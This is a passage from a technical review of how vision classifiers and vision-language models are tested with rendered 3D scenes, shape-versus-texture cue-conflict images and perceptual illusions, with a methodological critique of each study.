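where V is the corners of the triangles, T the textures, B the background image, C the camera settings and L the lighting. To change an object's pose, the program multiplies the coordinates of each corner by three rotation matrices and adds a shift. The rotations are yaw (turning like a car on a road), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and roll (tipping sideways). The textures, background, camera and lamp stay exactly as they were.

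However, changing one setting can alter several properties of the picture, as with the mug and the dot arrays. For example, moving an object away from the camera also makes it cover fewer pixels.

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D meshes and kept the best 30, which were 20 vehicles and 10 things found near roads, such as traffic lights and park benches. They rendered each object against a plain background at random positions and rotations. The classifier Inception-v3 correctly labeled the median object in only 3.09% of poses. Lighting made little difference, and accuracy was much higher for balls, which look similar from every side.

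The 3.09% figure depends on which poses the researchers sampled. A distant, upside-down bus was as likely to appear as an upright one nearby, and most correct answers came when the object was close. On 36 upright views of each object, rotated only about its vertical axis, Inception-v3 was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% on ImageNet photographs. The 3.09% therefore measures the share of possible poses the classifier can handle, not how often it would fail on a road.

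A second experiment varied one setting at a time. For each object, the researchers started from 100 poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and tried 100 new values of one setting. The median failure rate was 83% for pitch, 81% for roll, 81% for distance and 69% for yaw, but only 49% for vertical position and 42% for horizontal position. A change in pitch of about 8 degrees was typically enough to cause a mistake. The classifier does not seem to have a concept of a fire engine that applies regardless of how the object is turned.

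The researchers also found that AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses on which Inception-v3 was confidently wrong. They took this as evidence that the networks share weaknesses, but AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so its error rate could hardly have been higher on the poses that fooled Inception-v3.

Retraining is better evidence of what the network had learned. Retraining AlexNet on misclassified poses of the 30 objects reduced its error rate on those objects to 6.7%, but its error rate on seven new objects from the same categories was still 89.2%. The network had mostly learned to recognise particular meshes in strange poses.

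### Comparing renders with photographs

A classifier trained on photographs might fail on renders because they look artificial. The high accuracy on ordinary views is evidence against this, although Alcorn and colleagues had selected their meshes partly because Inception-v3 recognised them. They also took photographs of real objects from the internet, removed each object with photo-editing software, and rendered a matching mesh in the same pose on the remaining background. Across 56 such pairs, Inception-v3 gave the photograph and the render the same top label 71% of the time. The labels differed for the other pairs even though the pose and background matched closely.

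The researchers then started from 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and rendered matching scenes. When the photograph showed an unusual view, the classifier also failed on 98.3% of the renders. But the classifier fails on most renders of unusual views, whether or not it would fail on the matching photographs, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. When the misclassified photograph looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture, the classifier got about 45% of the renders right, so renders can also be easier than photographs.

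*3DB* (2021), a framework that uses rendered scenes to find faults in vision models, used a better balanced check. For each object, the researchers chose five renders that a model had classified correctly and five it had misclassified. They then arranged the real object in a room to match each render and photographed it. The model's success or failure on the photograph matched its result on the render in 85% of cases. Because half of the renders were failures, agreement would be 50% if the two results were unrelated, however easy or hard the photographs were. Since the results disagreed in the other 15% of cases, any single surprising failure is worth checking against a photograph.

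Researchers can also move towards realism in steps. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) examines how well the viewing direction can be read from the activations of vision models. The simplest scenes contain a red and a blue sphere. The researchers re-rendered the same views with cylinders or cubes instead of spheres, or with a different light, floor or pair of colours, and then varied all of these at once. In the last version, they replaced the simple shapes with scans of household objects under realistic lighting. The camera positions and the centres of the objects stayed the same throughout, so a change in accuracy between versions cannot come from the viewpoints.

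### Poor meshes and missing concepts

A classifier may fail to recognise a rendered frog because it lacks a concept of frogs that is robust to the change in the scene, or because the mesh is crude, has the wrong texture or depicts an unusual frog. *PUG* (2023), a set of rendered datasets from Meta and two research groups in Montreal, shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart.

The researchers used Unreal Engine, software for making video games, to render 88,328 images of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet categories. They changed one factor at a time from a default scene, so the images cannot be used to study how factors interact. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of the 11 models they tested, averaged over the levels of each factor.

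| Model | ImageNet photographs | Object's yaw | Size | Background | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 35.7 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.4 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 52.9 | 42.0 | 19.1 |

ViT-Large is the most accurate of the three on photographs but not on any of the rendered sets. Accuracy on photographs did not correlate significantly with accuracy on renders across all 11 models, although with so few models only a strong correlation would have been significant.

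The low scores are harder to interpret. Turning an upright object is a mild change, yet ResNet50 was right only 38.0% of the time, whereas Inception-v3 had scored 83.2% on similar views of the 30 objects that Alcorn and colleagues selected. The two experiments used different models and categories, but mesh quality probably accounts for part of the gap. According to the *PUG* documentation, the quality of the objects varies significantly, and the researchers did not filter out images in which something hides the object. To measure the effect of turning an object, a researcher should compare each view with the default view of the same mesh and exclude meshes that the model never recognises.

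Lighting appears to be the most damaging factor, but it is confounded with the scene. The researchers varied the colour of the light only in an opera house, while they varied yaw and size on an open salt flat, so the models may have failed because of the opera house rather than the light. Pictures of the same objects in the opera house under ordinary light would be the right baseline.

Another dataset in the collection does contain every combination of its factors: 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. The researchers used it to study how nine vision-language models encode these factors. They measured how the list of numbers a model uses to represent a whole image changed when only the background changed. The changes pointed in much the same direction for different animals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78, where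 1 means exactly the same direction. The similarity was 0.15 for changes of texture and 0.06 for changes of size. The models therefore encoded a change of background largely independently of the animal, but did not encode a change of size as consistently.

### MAPS and sensitivity to scene factors

*MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) introduced the broadest current dataset and rendering program of this kind. The dataset has 2,618 meshes from 560 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Coverage is best for manufactured objects and worst for mammals and birds, partly because the dataset includes only five of ImageNet's 118 dog breeds.

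The program renders new images on demand, so researchers can set nine factors to any value within a range. Four are the camera's distance, elevation, roll and azimuth (its horizontal angle around the object). Three are the azimuth, elevation and power of the light, and two are the hue and saturation of a plain background.

The researchers first checked that classifiers could recognise the objects. People had inspected every mesh, but a classifier might still never correctly label a mesh that looks right to a person. For each mesh, a search program proposed a few scenes, rendered them and scored them by the probability a classifier gave the correct category. It then proposed new scenes similar to the best ones, and stopped when the classifier ranked the correct category first. AlexNet recognised 98.6% of the meshes in at least one scene, and ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 each recognised 99.5%.

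All three classifiers failed on five meshes, most of them long objects such as a bullet train and a steam locomotive. The camera's minimum distance caused these failures, though they could have been mistaken for signs of poor meshes or missing concepts. The program scales every object to fit in a sphere of the same size, so a long, thin object covers few pixels even at that distance. When the researchers let the camera come closer, ViT-B/16 recognised all five.

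The check is good at ruling out unrecognisable meshes, but a mesh needs only one recognisable view to pass. Because the search selected for scenes that a classifier gets right, it might have found an odd one that the classifier gets right for the wrong reason. This is unlikely to be common, since the median search with ViT-B/16 needed only seven rounds. A mesh that passes can also be hard to recognise in other images. Even a person might not recognise the train from below at the maximum distance.

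For the main experiment, Galella and colleagues took the meshes from 100 categories and rendered 5,000 images of each. They chose the scenes by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each factor into as many slices as there are images, uses each slice once, and combines the slices of different factors at random. This covers every range evenly and leaves the factors almost uncorrelated, without requiring every combination. They gave the images to 20 classifiers and recorded the margin for each image:

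margin = score of the correct category − highest score of any other category

A positive margin means a correct answer. Unlike accuracy, the margin also shows how close the classifier came to changing its answer. The researchers then used regression to predict the margin from the nine factors, separately for each classifier and mesh. They standardized all the variables, so a coefficient of −0.4 for distance, for example, would mean that moving the camera one standard deviation farther away lowers the margin by 0.4 standard deviations.

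The researchers also fitted a regression with squared terms and interactions between pairs of factors, because a linear regression would miss a factor that lowers the margin at both ends of its range. In this second version, the margin fell sharply when the camera was very high or very low. Distance had the largest effect in the linear version. Distance and elevation were among the three most important factors for every classifier, while lighting mattered less.

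These rankings depend on how widely each parameter varied. The camera's distance varied from 1 to 8, so an object at the far end covers roughly a sixty-fourth of the area it covers at the near end. If distance had varied only from 1 to 2, it would probably have mattered less. The effect of distance also cannot be separated from the loss of detail when the object appears small. Galella and colleagues plausibly suggest that distant and extreme views are rare in ImageNet, but they did not measure how often such views occur.

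The ranges are the same for every classifier, which makes comparisons between classifiers more reliable. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet have almost identical accuracy on ImageNet, at 69.76% and 69.78%, and similar accuracy on the rendered images. But they differ markedly in their sensitivity to background saturation and light power, which a single accuracy score would not show.

The researchers also grouped the classifiers by their patterns of sensitivity. ConvNeXt, a recent family of convolutional networks, was closer to transformers than to older convolutional networks. The researchers attribute this to design features that ConvNeXt borrowed from transformers. However, the three ConvNeXt models and the five transformers are also the eight most accurate on ImageNet, so accuracy could explain the grouping instead.

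### Swapping colours and positions

Unlike classifiers, which can only name an object, vision-language models can also be asked where it is. In one *PUG* experiment, ten of these models chose between two captions for a picture of a single animal. The captions differed only in whether they placed the animal on the left or the right. Accuracy ranged from 46.7% to 52.0%, while guessing would give 50%.

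Models that cannot match a caption to a position may still encode the position. Wang and Gao looked for a representation of three-dimensional layout in two small vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026). They rendered scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey background and showed the models a series of views from a moving camera.

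For 50 of the scenes, they made two altered versions with the same camera path. The colour swap gave every object another object's colour without moving it, and the position swap moved every object to another object's position without changing its colour. They asked Qwen roughly nine questions per scene and counted how often its answer for an altered version differed from its answer for the original.

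| Question | Changed after colour swap | Changed after position swap |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer to a third | 41.0% | 48.6% |
| Whether one object is to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another | 3.5% | 7.3% |

Wang and Gao argue that a model that represents position separately should give the same answers when only the colours change. They conclude from the 41.0% that colour dominates the model's spatial reasoning.

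The experiment cannot support this conclusion, because the questions identify objects by colour. Suppose the question is whether the blue sphere or the green sphere is closer to a cube. If the two spheres swap colours, the correct answer changes from blue to green although nothing has moved. A model that encoded colour and position perfectly and separately would also change its answer. Some questions may also have lost their meaning, since a scene that had a magenta cube may not have one after the swap.

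The position swap has a different problem. Moving the objects at random should reverse the correct answer to a two-way question about half the time, so a perfect model and one that guessed would both change about 50% of their answers. The 48.6% therefore does not distinguish between them. The 7.3% in the second row is more informative, because about half of the correct answers should have changed there too, but the model mostly kept its original answers. It seems to have made little use of the layout for these questions.

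A better version would update the names in the question after each colour swap, so that the question still refers to the same objects, and would score the answers as right or wrong. If the model encodes and uses the two properties separately, its accuracy should then be the same for every colouring.

The evidence from the models' activations is also mixed. Wang and Gao trained probes on Qwen's activations for each object. The probes identified shape perfectly and colour 51% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. For the horizontal coordinate x, the probe did slightly worse than always guessing the average. For z, it explained 28% of the variation. Wang and Gao suggest this may come from cues to depth, but z is height in these scenes. Every object rests on the floor with its centre at a height equal to its radius, so the probe may just have detected the object's size.

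There is better evidence of separate encoding in the middle layers. Wang and Gao averaged the activations for each kind of object, such as red cubes, over many scenes with different layouts. Each average should contain what objects of that kind have in common and little about where any of them was. When they removed the directions in which these averages varied, objects that were close together had more similar activations than before. This suggests that layout is encoded partly separately from colour and shape, although layout information makes up a very small part of the activations.

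To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers added a vector to an object's activations along the probe's direction for x. The probe's estimate of x moved the expected way in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 of 60 for a control vector of equal length. But they had chosen the first vector to move the probe's estimate and the control vector to leave it unchanged. They did not measure whether the model's answers changed, so the experiment does not show that the model uses the direction.

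Wang and Gao also fine-tuned both models on the rendered scenes, with a penalty when objects close together in the scene had very different activations. On VSI-Bench, a test with videos of real places, Qwen's accuracy was 35.6% with the penalty and 29.3% after the same training without it, and InternVL3's was 42.4% with the penalty and 36.7% without it. They reported the best result from several penalty strengths for each model, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. The improvement is still evidence that training on simple rendered scenes can carry over to natural images, but it does not show how the original models answered spatial questions.

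## Shape against texture in image classifiers

A photograph of a cat contains both the shape of a cat and the texture of its fur, so a classifier that labels it correctly could be using either. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and convolutional networks (CNNs) on black silhouettes and line drawings, which keep the shape but remove the texture. The networks did much worse than the people. But they had trained on photographs, not line drawings, so they may have failed because the images were unfamiliar rather than because the texture was missing.

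The researchers therefore kept both shape and texture and made them disagree. In a cue-conflict stimulus, two cues point to different answers, as when the word "red" appears in blue ink in the Stroop task. Their best-known example combines the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People usually called such a picture a cat, while the networks usually called it an elephant.

### Making and scoring the conflict

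A renderer could wrap elephant skin around a mesh of a cat, but Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which needs only two pictures and a trained network. The method describes the first picture, the cat, by the activations it produces in a deep layer of the network, which record roughly what is where. It describes the second picture, the elephant skin, by how strongly each pair of features occurs together:

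Gₖₗ = Σₚ Fₖ(p) × Fₗ(p)

Here Fₖ(p) is the activation of feature k at position p. Because the sum runs over every position, G records which strokes and colours occur together but not where they occur. An algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its activations resemble the cat's and its G resembles the elephant skin's.

The researchers used 16 categories, with ten pictures of objects and three of textures for each. They blended these into five images for every combination of a shape category and a texture category, 1,280 in total. The two categories were the same in 80 images and conflicted in the other 1,200. All four networks in the study had correctly classified every source picture.

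Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told them that there was no right answer. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match the shape or the texture. People's shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

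Geirhos and colleagues also showed that training can change the preference. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. Shapes are less necessary for classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of images when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% when trained and tested on repainted ones.

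### How much of the picture each cue fills

Style transfer covers the whole picture, including the background, with elephant skin, while the cat occupies only part of it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) tested whether this difference in area could produce the preference for texture.

The researchers began with simple artificial images containing three shapes, three textures and four colours. They trained networks on classes defined by two features each, such as a plus sign with a blue circle, and then tested them on images that combined features from different classes. The networks classified these images by whichever feature covered more pixels, whether it was a shape, a texture or a colour. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the order of preference. Preference for a feature also fell when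 its colour varied, when it looked more like another feature, or when it was missing from some training images.

Wolff and Wolff then tested an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, changing only the cue-conflict images. The table's last two columns are calculated from the bias they report and the share of images that the network classified by either cue.

| Images | Shape bias | Images given the shape label | Images given the texture label |
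|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% |

Shrinking the object shifts the same network from a strong texture bias to a strong shape bias without retraining. The researchers suggest this happens because the textured area falls with the square of the object's size, while the length of its outline falls only in proportion to it.

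A white background removes texture but also gives the object a crisp outline. Wolff and Wolff also tested a landscape background, which helps separate these effects because it removes the elephant skin but is still busy. The shape bias with the landscape was 55.2%, so about three-quarters of the increase remained without the plain background.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, reached a similar result with a method borrowed from research on children. A child sees an object with a made-up name, then chooses whether an object of the same shape or one of the same texture shares that name. The researchers gave networks three such images and compared the activations in the second-to-last layer. They counted a shape decision if the first image's activations were more similar to those of the shape match, and they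 discarded no trials.

The shape bias of every model rose as the researchers faded the background texture to white in six steps. For ResNet-50 it rose from 2% to slightly above 50%, and for two vision transformers it reached 70 to 80%. However, a ResNet-50 with random weights also had a fairly strong shape bias. The first image and its shape match showed the same silhouette in the same place, so overlapping pixels alone could make their activations similar. The researchers then moved the objects to random positions, and every model still chose shape more often than texture. With unfamiliar shapes and textures in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 fell to about chance, while the trained version scored higher. This comparison is the study's best evidence that training on photographs teaches a network something about shape.

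Geirhos and colleagues had already tried a white background, filling silhouettes with pieces of texture images. The networks' texture bias was weaker but did not disappear. Both later teams attribute the difference to changes inside the outline. Filling a silhouette erases a cat's eyes and the edges of its legs, which style transfer partly preserves. The two kinds of stimulus therefore preserve different amounts of shape information, though both are called cue conflict.

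The background also affects how researchers interpret stylised training. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) compared ordinary networks with networks trained on stylised images. Removing the background texture raised the ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as stylised training did on the standard images. A higher shape bias after stylised training may therefore mean that the network has learned to ignore textured backgrounds, without representing shapes any better.

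### What the texture contains and what people clicked on

For animals, a texture picture was a close-up of skin or fur. Bottles and clocks have no distinctive surface, so Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many bottles or many clocks side by side. Style transfer can carry parts of those objects into the new image. If a network classifies an airplane covered in clocks as a clock, it may be responding to the round shape of a clock face.

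*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and adds that the transferred texture also carries colour. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests for leakage between the cues by comparing how well networks recognised each category from its transferred texture with how well they recognised it from silhouettes and line drawings. The two were correlated, which they should not be if the texture contained no shape. The transferred shape was also impure, because accuracy on it was related to accuracy on line drawings but much less to accuracy on silhouettes. These correlations are only suggestive, because there were just 16 categories and some may be easy to recognise from any cue.

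Kim and colleagues also asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the cue-conflict images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. The people in the original experiment may often have answered with the shape because they couldn't identify the texture. If so, their 95.9% partly measures how recognisable the two cues were.

The response screen may also have pushed participants toward shape. The 16 icons were silhouettes of the objects, so someone who noticed both a cat and elephant skin had to choose among pictures of shapes. In a control, Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore shape and click on the texture. These people still showed a substantial shape bias, which the researchers took as evidence that people find it extremely hard to ignore shape. But the control used the same icons and the same textures that Kim's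 participants had trouble naming.

Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with category names in their own experiment, but they did not show participants cue-conflict images, so it remains unclear how much the icons mattered. The icons could have exaggerated the difference between people and networks by raising people's shape bias, but they cannot explain why ResNet-50's shape bias was only 22.1%, because the networks never saw the icons.

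### Removing one cue at a time

Even a perfect cue-conflict image would show only which cue a classifier follows when shape and texture disagree, and they rarely disagree in ordinary photographs. To test how much a classifier's accuracy depends on each cue, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue in a normal photograph and left the others as intact as they could.

To disrupt shape, the researchers cut the photograph into a grid of square patches and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline but leaves large parts whole. They call this global shape suppression. A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts, which they call local shape suppression. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while largely preserving strong edges. They removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale.

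Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. Each person saw at most one version of each photograph. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy people and three of the networks kept.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
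| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The low score for local shape is good evidence against the simplest version of the texture hypothesis, because shuffling leaves the texture inside each patch intact. A classifier that only detected patches of fur should therefore have lost little accuracy, but the standard ResNet50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy.

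Some of that loss may come from the false edges between patches. As a control, the researchers drew the patch boundaries onto unshuffled photographs. These lines lowered the standard ResNet50's accuracy considerably, but shuffling lowered it much more. With an 8 by 8 grid, the model kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with shuffling. With a 4 by 4 grid, it kept 81% and 55%, respectively.

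The comparison between shape and texture is weaker, because the two operations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while shuffling with a 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. The 79.5% and 27.6% figures therefore compare the loss of about half the texture with the loss of more than four-fifths of the shape. If the filter had also removed more than four-fifths of the texture, ResNet50 might have lost far more accuracy.

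The choice of photographs matters too. Most of the 800 were those that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently. These probably show the object clearly in several ways at once, so the network can do without some of the texture. Burgert and colleagues also tested a ResNet50 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, without choosing photographs this way. On average it kept 62% of its accuracy with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape suppressed. Suppressing local shape still did more damage in 88% of the categories. The selection of photographs may not account for the whole difference between 62% and 79.5%, because telling apart 1,000 categories is harder than telling apart 16.

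Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for unequal strength. They described each photograph with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how well these separated the 16 categories:

J = spread between categories / spread within categories

degradation = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

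If an alteration reduces J from 4 to 3, its degradation is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred the photographs to suppress texture and warped them to suppress shape, each by varying amounts, then compared the effects at equal degradation. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. They conclude that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found.

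Jiang and colleagues also changed both operations, so the matching may not be what reversed the result. They replaced patch shuffling with warping the photographs, which avoids false edges, and the bilateral filter with an ordinary blur, which softens outlines as well as surfaces. At a typical setting, one of their two measures of shape fell to 57% of its original value, so damage to shape may explain some of the accuracy lost under blur.

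Their measure also has a problem, because they fitted it to the same 800 photographs that they then altered, using up to 512 dimensions. With so many dimensions and so few photographs, categories can appear well separated because of accidental details, and any alteration that disturbs those details counts as degradation. The study shows that whether shape or texture ranks higher can depend on how a researcher suppresses them, but it doesn't establish which of the two a CNN relies on more.

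Comparing two networks, or a network with people, avoids much of this difficulty because both receive the same altered images. When local shape was suppressed, people kept 76.3% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet50 kept 27.6%. An overly strong shuffle cannot explain that difference, and the choice of photographs should have favoured the network. With modern training, the same architecture kept 61.8%. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing look much like textures, lost more accuracy from texture suppression than networks trained on everyday photographs.

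### Scoring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues found two faults in the scoring of cue-conflict experiments. A network that gives the shape label to 8% of the images and the texture label to 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that gives them to 80% and 20%, even though the second recognises both cues ten times as often. The score can also rise while the network labels fewer images by shape. In Wolff and Wolff's experiment, shrinking the object from 50% to 25% of its size raised the shape bias slightly, but the share of images labelled by shape fell from 50% to 38%.

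The other fault is that the experiment restricts the labels. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 categories, but the experiment uses only those that belong to its 16 broader categories. Suppose an image has the shape of a cat, and a network's first choice is "rabbit", which is outside the 16, and its second is "cat". The experiment records "cat" and counts the shape as recognised. Across the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, average accuracy on the cue-conflict images was 4% for shape and 21% for texture with all labels available, and 20% and 30% with restricted labels. The effect on the bias score varies between networks. For a standard ResNet-50, the score changed only from 19% to 22%.

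The researchers built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, from 6,000 photographs. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. To make a shape image, a program finds the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them. People then removed the poor images. In a test, 66 participants recognised 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images.

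Each image contains only one cue, and the score depends on where the correct category comes in the network's ranking of all the labels:

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

N is the number of images and rᵢ is the rank of the correct category for image i. An image counts as 1 if the correct category ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second and 0.01 if it ranks hundredth, whereas ordinary accuracy treats second and hundredth place alike. Shape and texture each have a separate score. The following networks all have the ResNet-50 architecture.

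| Training | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Blended and partly masked photographs | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary and stylised photographs | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Photographs with small adversarial changes | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Adversarial changes are slight alterations to the pixels, calculated to cause mistakes. The network trained on the largest changes of their type in the study has the highest shape bias of these four networks and the lowest shape sensitivity. The network trained on blended photographs recognises both cues much better than the standard network, but its shape bias is slightly lower. Ranking the networks by the first column alone would almost reverse their order by how well they recognise shapes.

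The new measure's scores also make sense for a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which can detect very little shape. The network scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture.

REFINED-BIAS measures shape on hourglasses and texture on strawberries, so the standard ResNet-50's nearly equal scores do not mean that it would recognise a cat equally well from its outline and its fur. Kim and colleagues divide shape sensitivity by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity and call the result shape preference, but the two cues never appear in the same image, so the network never has to choose between them.

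The results also depend on the choice of categories. Kim and colleagues tested the benchmark with four kinds of training that they expected to favour shape. All four raised this ratio significantly, although none had a significant effect when the categories were less distinctive. Kim and colleagues consider distinctive categories necessary for a reliable measurement, but many objects in ordinary photographs cannot be identified so clearly from a single cue.

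Researchers still use the older ratio. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports it as a median over categories, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) uses its own cue-conflict images to argue that language guidance shifts networks from texture towards shape. An increase in the ratio alone does not show whether a network has become better at recognising shape or worse at recognising texture.

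### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

These experiments measure three quantities. Preference under conflict is how often a network's answer matches one cue when another indicates a different class. Reliance is how much accuracy the network loses when a researcher weakens a cue in an otherwise normal image. Sensitivity is how well the network recognises an object from one cue alone.

A single network can score differently on sensitivity, reliance and shape bias. Suppose that a network recognises 90% of cats from their outline alone and 90% from their fur alone. It is highly sensitive to both cues but may rely on neither, because either is enough when the other is missing. When it is shown cats with elephant skin, a small difference in the strength of the two cues could decide the answer, so its shape bias could be close to 0% or to 100%.

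Whether the standard ResNet-50 favours shape or texture depends heavily on the images. It favours texture when texture fills the picture and shape when the background is plain. Its accuracy clearly relies on the local arrangement of parts, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether it relies even more on texture. It can recognise some categories from contours alone and others from texture alone.

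The original finding therefore holds in a narrower form. On images covered with a conflicting texture, ImageNet-trained CNNs mostly answered with the texture and people mostly with the shape. Some of that difference probably comes from the icons and from textures that people could not identify. Repeating the experiment with written category names, plain backgrounds and cues that people recognise equally well would give a better estimate of the remaining difference.

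None of the three quantities shows what a network encodes. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work that found information about shape in a network's intermediate layers even when that information did not determine the output. A network that labels the picture "elephant" may therefore still encode the cat's shape.

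## Perception experiments on vision-language models

A vision-language model answers in words, so researchers can test it almost as they would a person. For example, they can show it a picture, ask which of two lines looks longer, and record the reply. Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on the physical properties of a stimulus, has many such experiments.

### Measuring a model that answers in words

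A common experiment varies a stimulus in small steps and plots how often an observer reports seeing it. The result is a psychometric curve, which resembles a tuning curve but shows the share of "yes" answers instead of the strength of a response. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed models patches of visual noise at graded contrasts and asked whether each image contained a pattern. They fitted the share of "yes" answers with

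P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

where c is the contrast, α sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which P is 50%. With α = 0.10 and β = 2, for example, it is about 0.083.

The threshold depends on how readily a model answers "yes" as well as on what it can detect. The formula assumes that the model never reports a pattern in a blank image, so a model that often does would appear more sensitive than it is. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also worded the question in 25 ways, for instance by replacing "pattern" with "texture", and some models' answers to the same images changed considerably.

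A person's answers vary from trial to trial, whereas a model set to choose its most probable word normally gives the same answer each time. To get varied answers, researchers can make tiny changes to the prompt or let the model choose words at random according to their probabilities. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) added between one and ten full stops to the prompt. The variation produced by either method is not comparable to differences between people.

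Reaction time is harder to adapt to models, because the time a model takes to answer depends partly on the computer running it. Researchers instead measure error rates or count reasoning tokens, the intermediate text that some models write before answering.

### Famous illusions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has fins pointing outwards and the other has fins folded inwards. Many books and web pages explain the illusion, so a model may call one line longer either because of how it processes the picture or because it recognises the figure.

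*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) altered classic illusions so that the correct answer changed, to test whether models were recalling the answer. GPT-5 answered correctly for 91.7% of the classic displays, such as those in which two lines really are equal, but for only 4.5% of the altered ones. In matched controls without the fins or other parts that cause the illusion, the same alteration reduced its accuracy from 96.6% to 52.2%. The comparison itself was therefore hard for GPT-5, but the famous figure made its performance much worse.

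In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) wrote a program that draws 25 illusions from parameters such as line width and fin angle. Each illusion has a normal version, a reversed version and a control without the illusion, with four variants of each, making 300 images in total. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with reasoning on and off, gave 460,800 answers in the main experiment and 478,880 including preliminary runs.

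Reversing the Müller-Lyer figure moves the outward fins from the top line to the bottom one, for example. A model that has memorised the answer "top", or simply favours that word, will be right about the illusion in one version and wrong in the other. For the 13 illusions that compare two sides, Watanabe calculated

D = answers naming the illusion side / all answers naming a side

A model that always answers "top" gets a D of 0.5, and one that always follows the fins gets 1. On the Müller-Lyer figure, Sonnet scored 1.00 and Haiku without reasoning scored 0.47. Sonnet was therefore responding to the fins in the image, but it could have done so without misjudging any lengths, by locating the fins and applying a rule it had read, that outward fins make a line look longer.

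Reversal does not help with yes-or-no illusions, because the expected answer is the same in both versions. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs create the impression of a triangle that isn't there. Watanabe's control turned the notches outwards, which removes the impression, but the models still reported a triangle in 90–100% of cases. They also reported movement in 94–100% of the controls for two motion illusions. They seem to have recognised the figure and given the usual answer.

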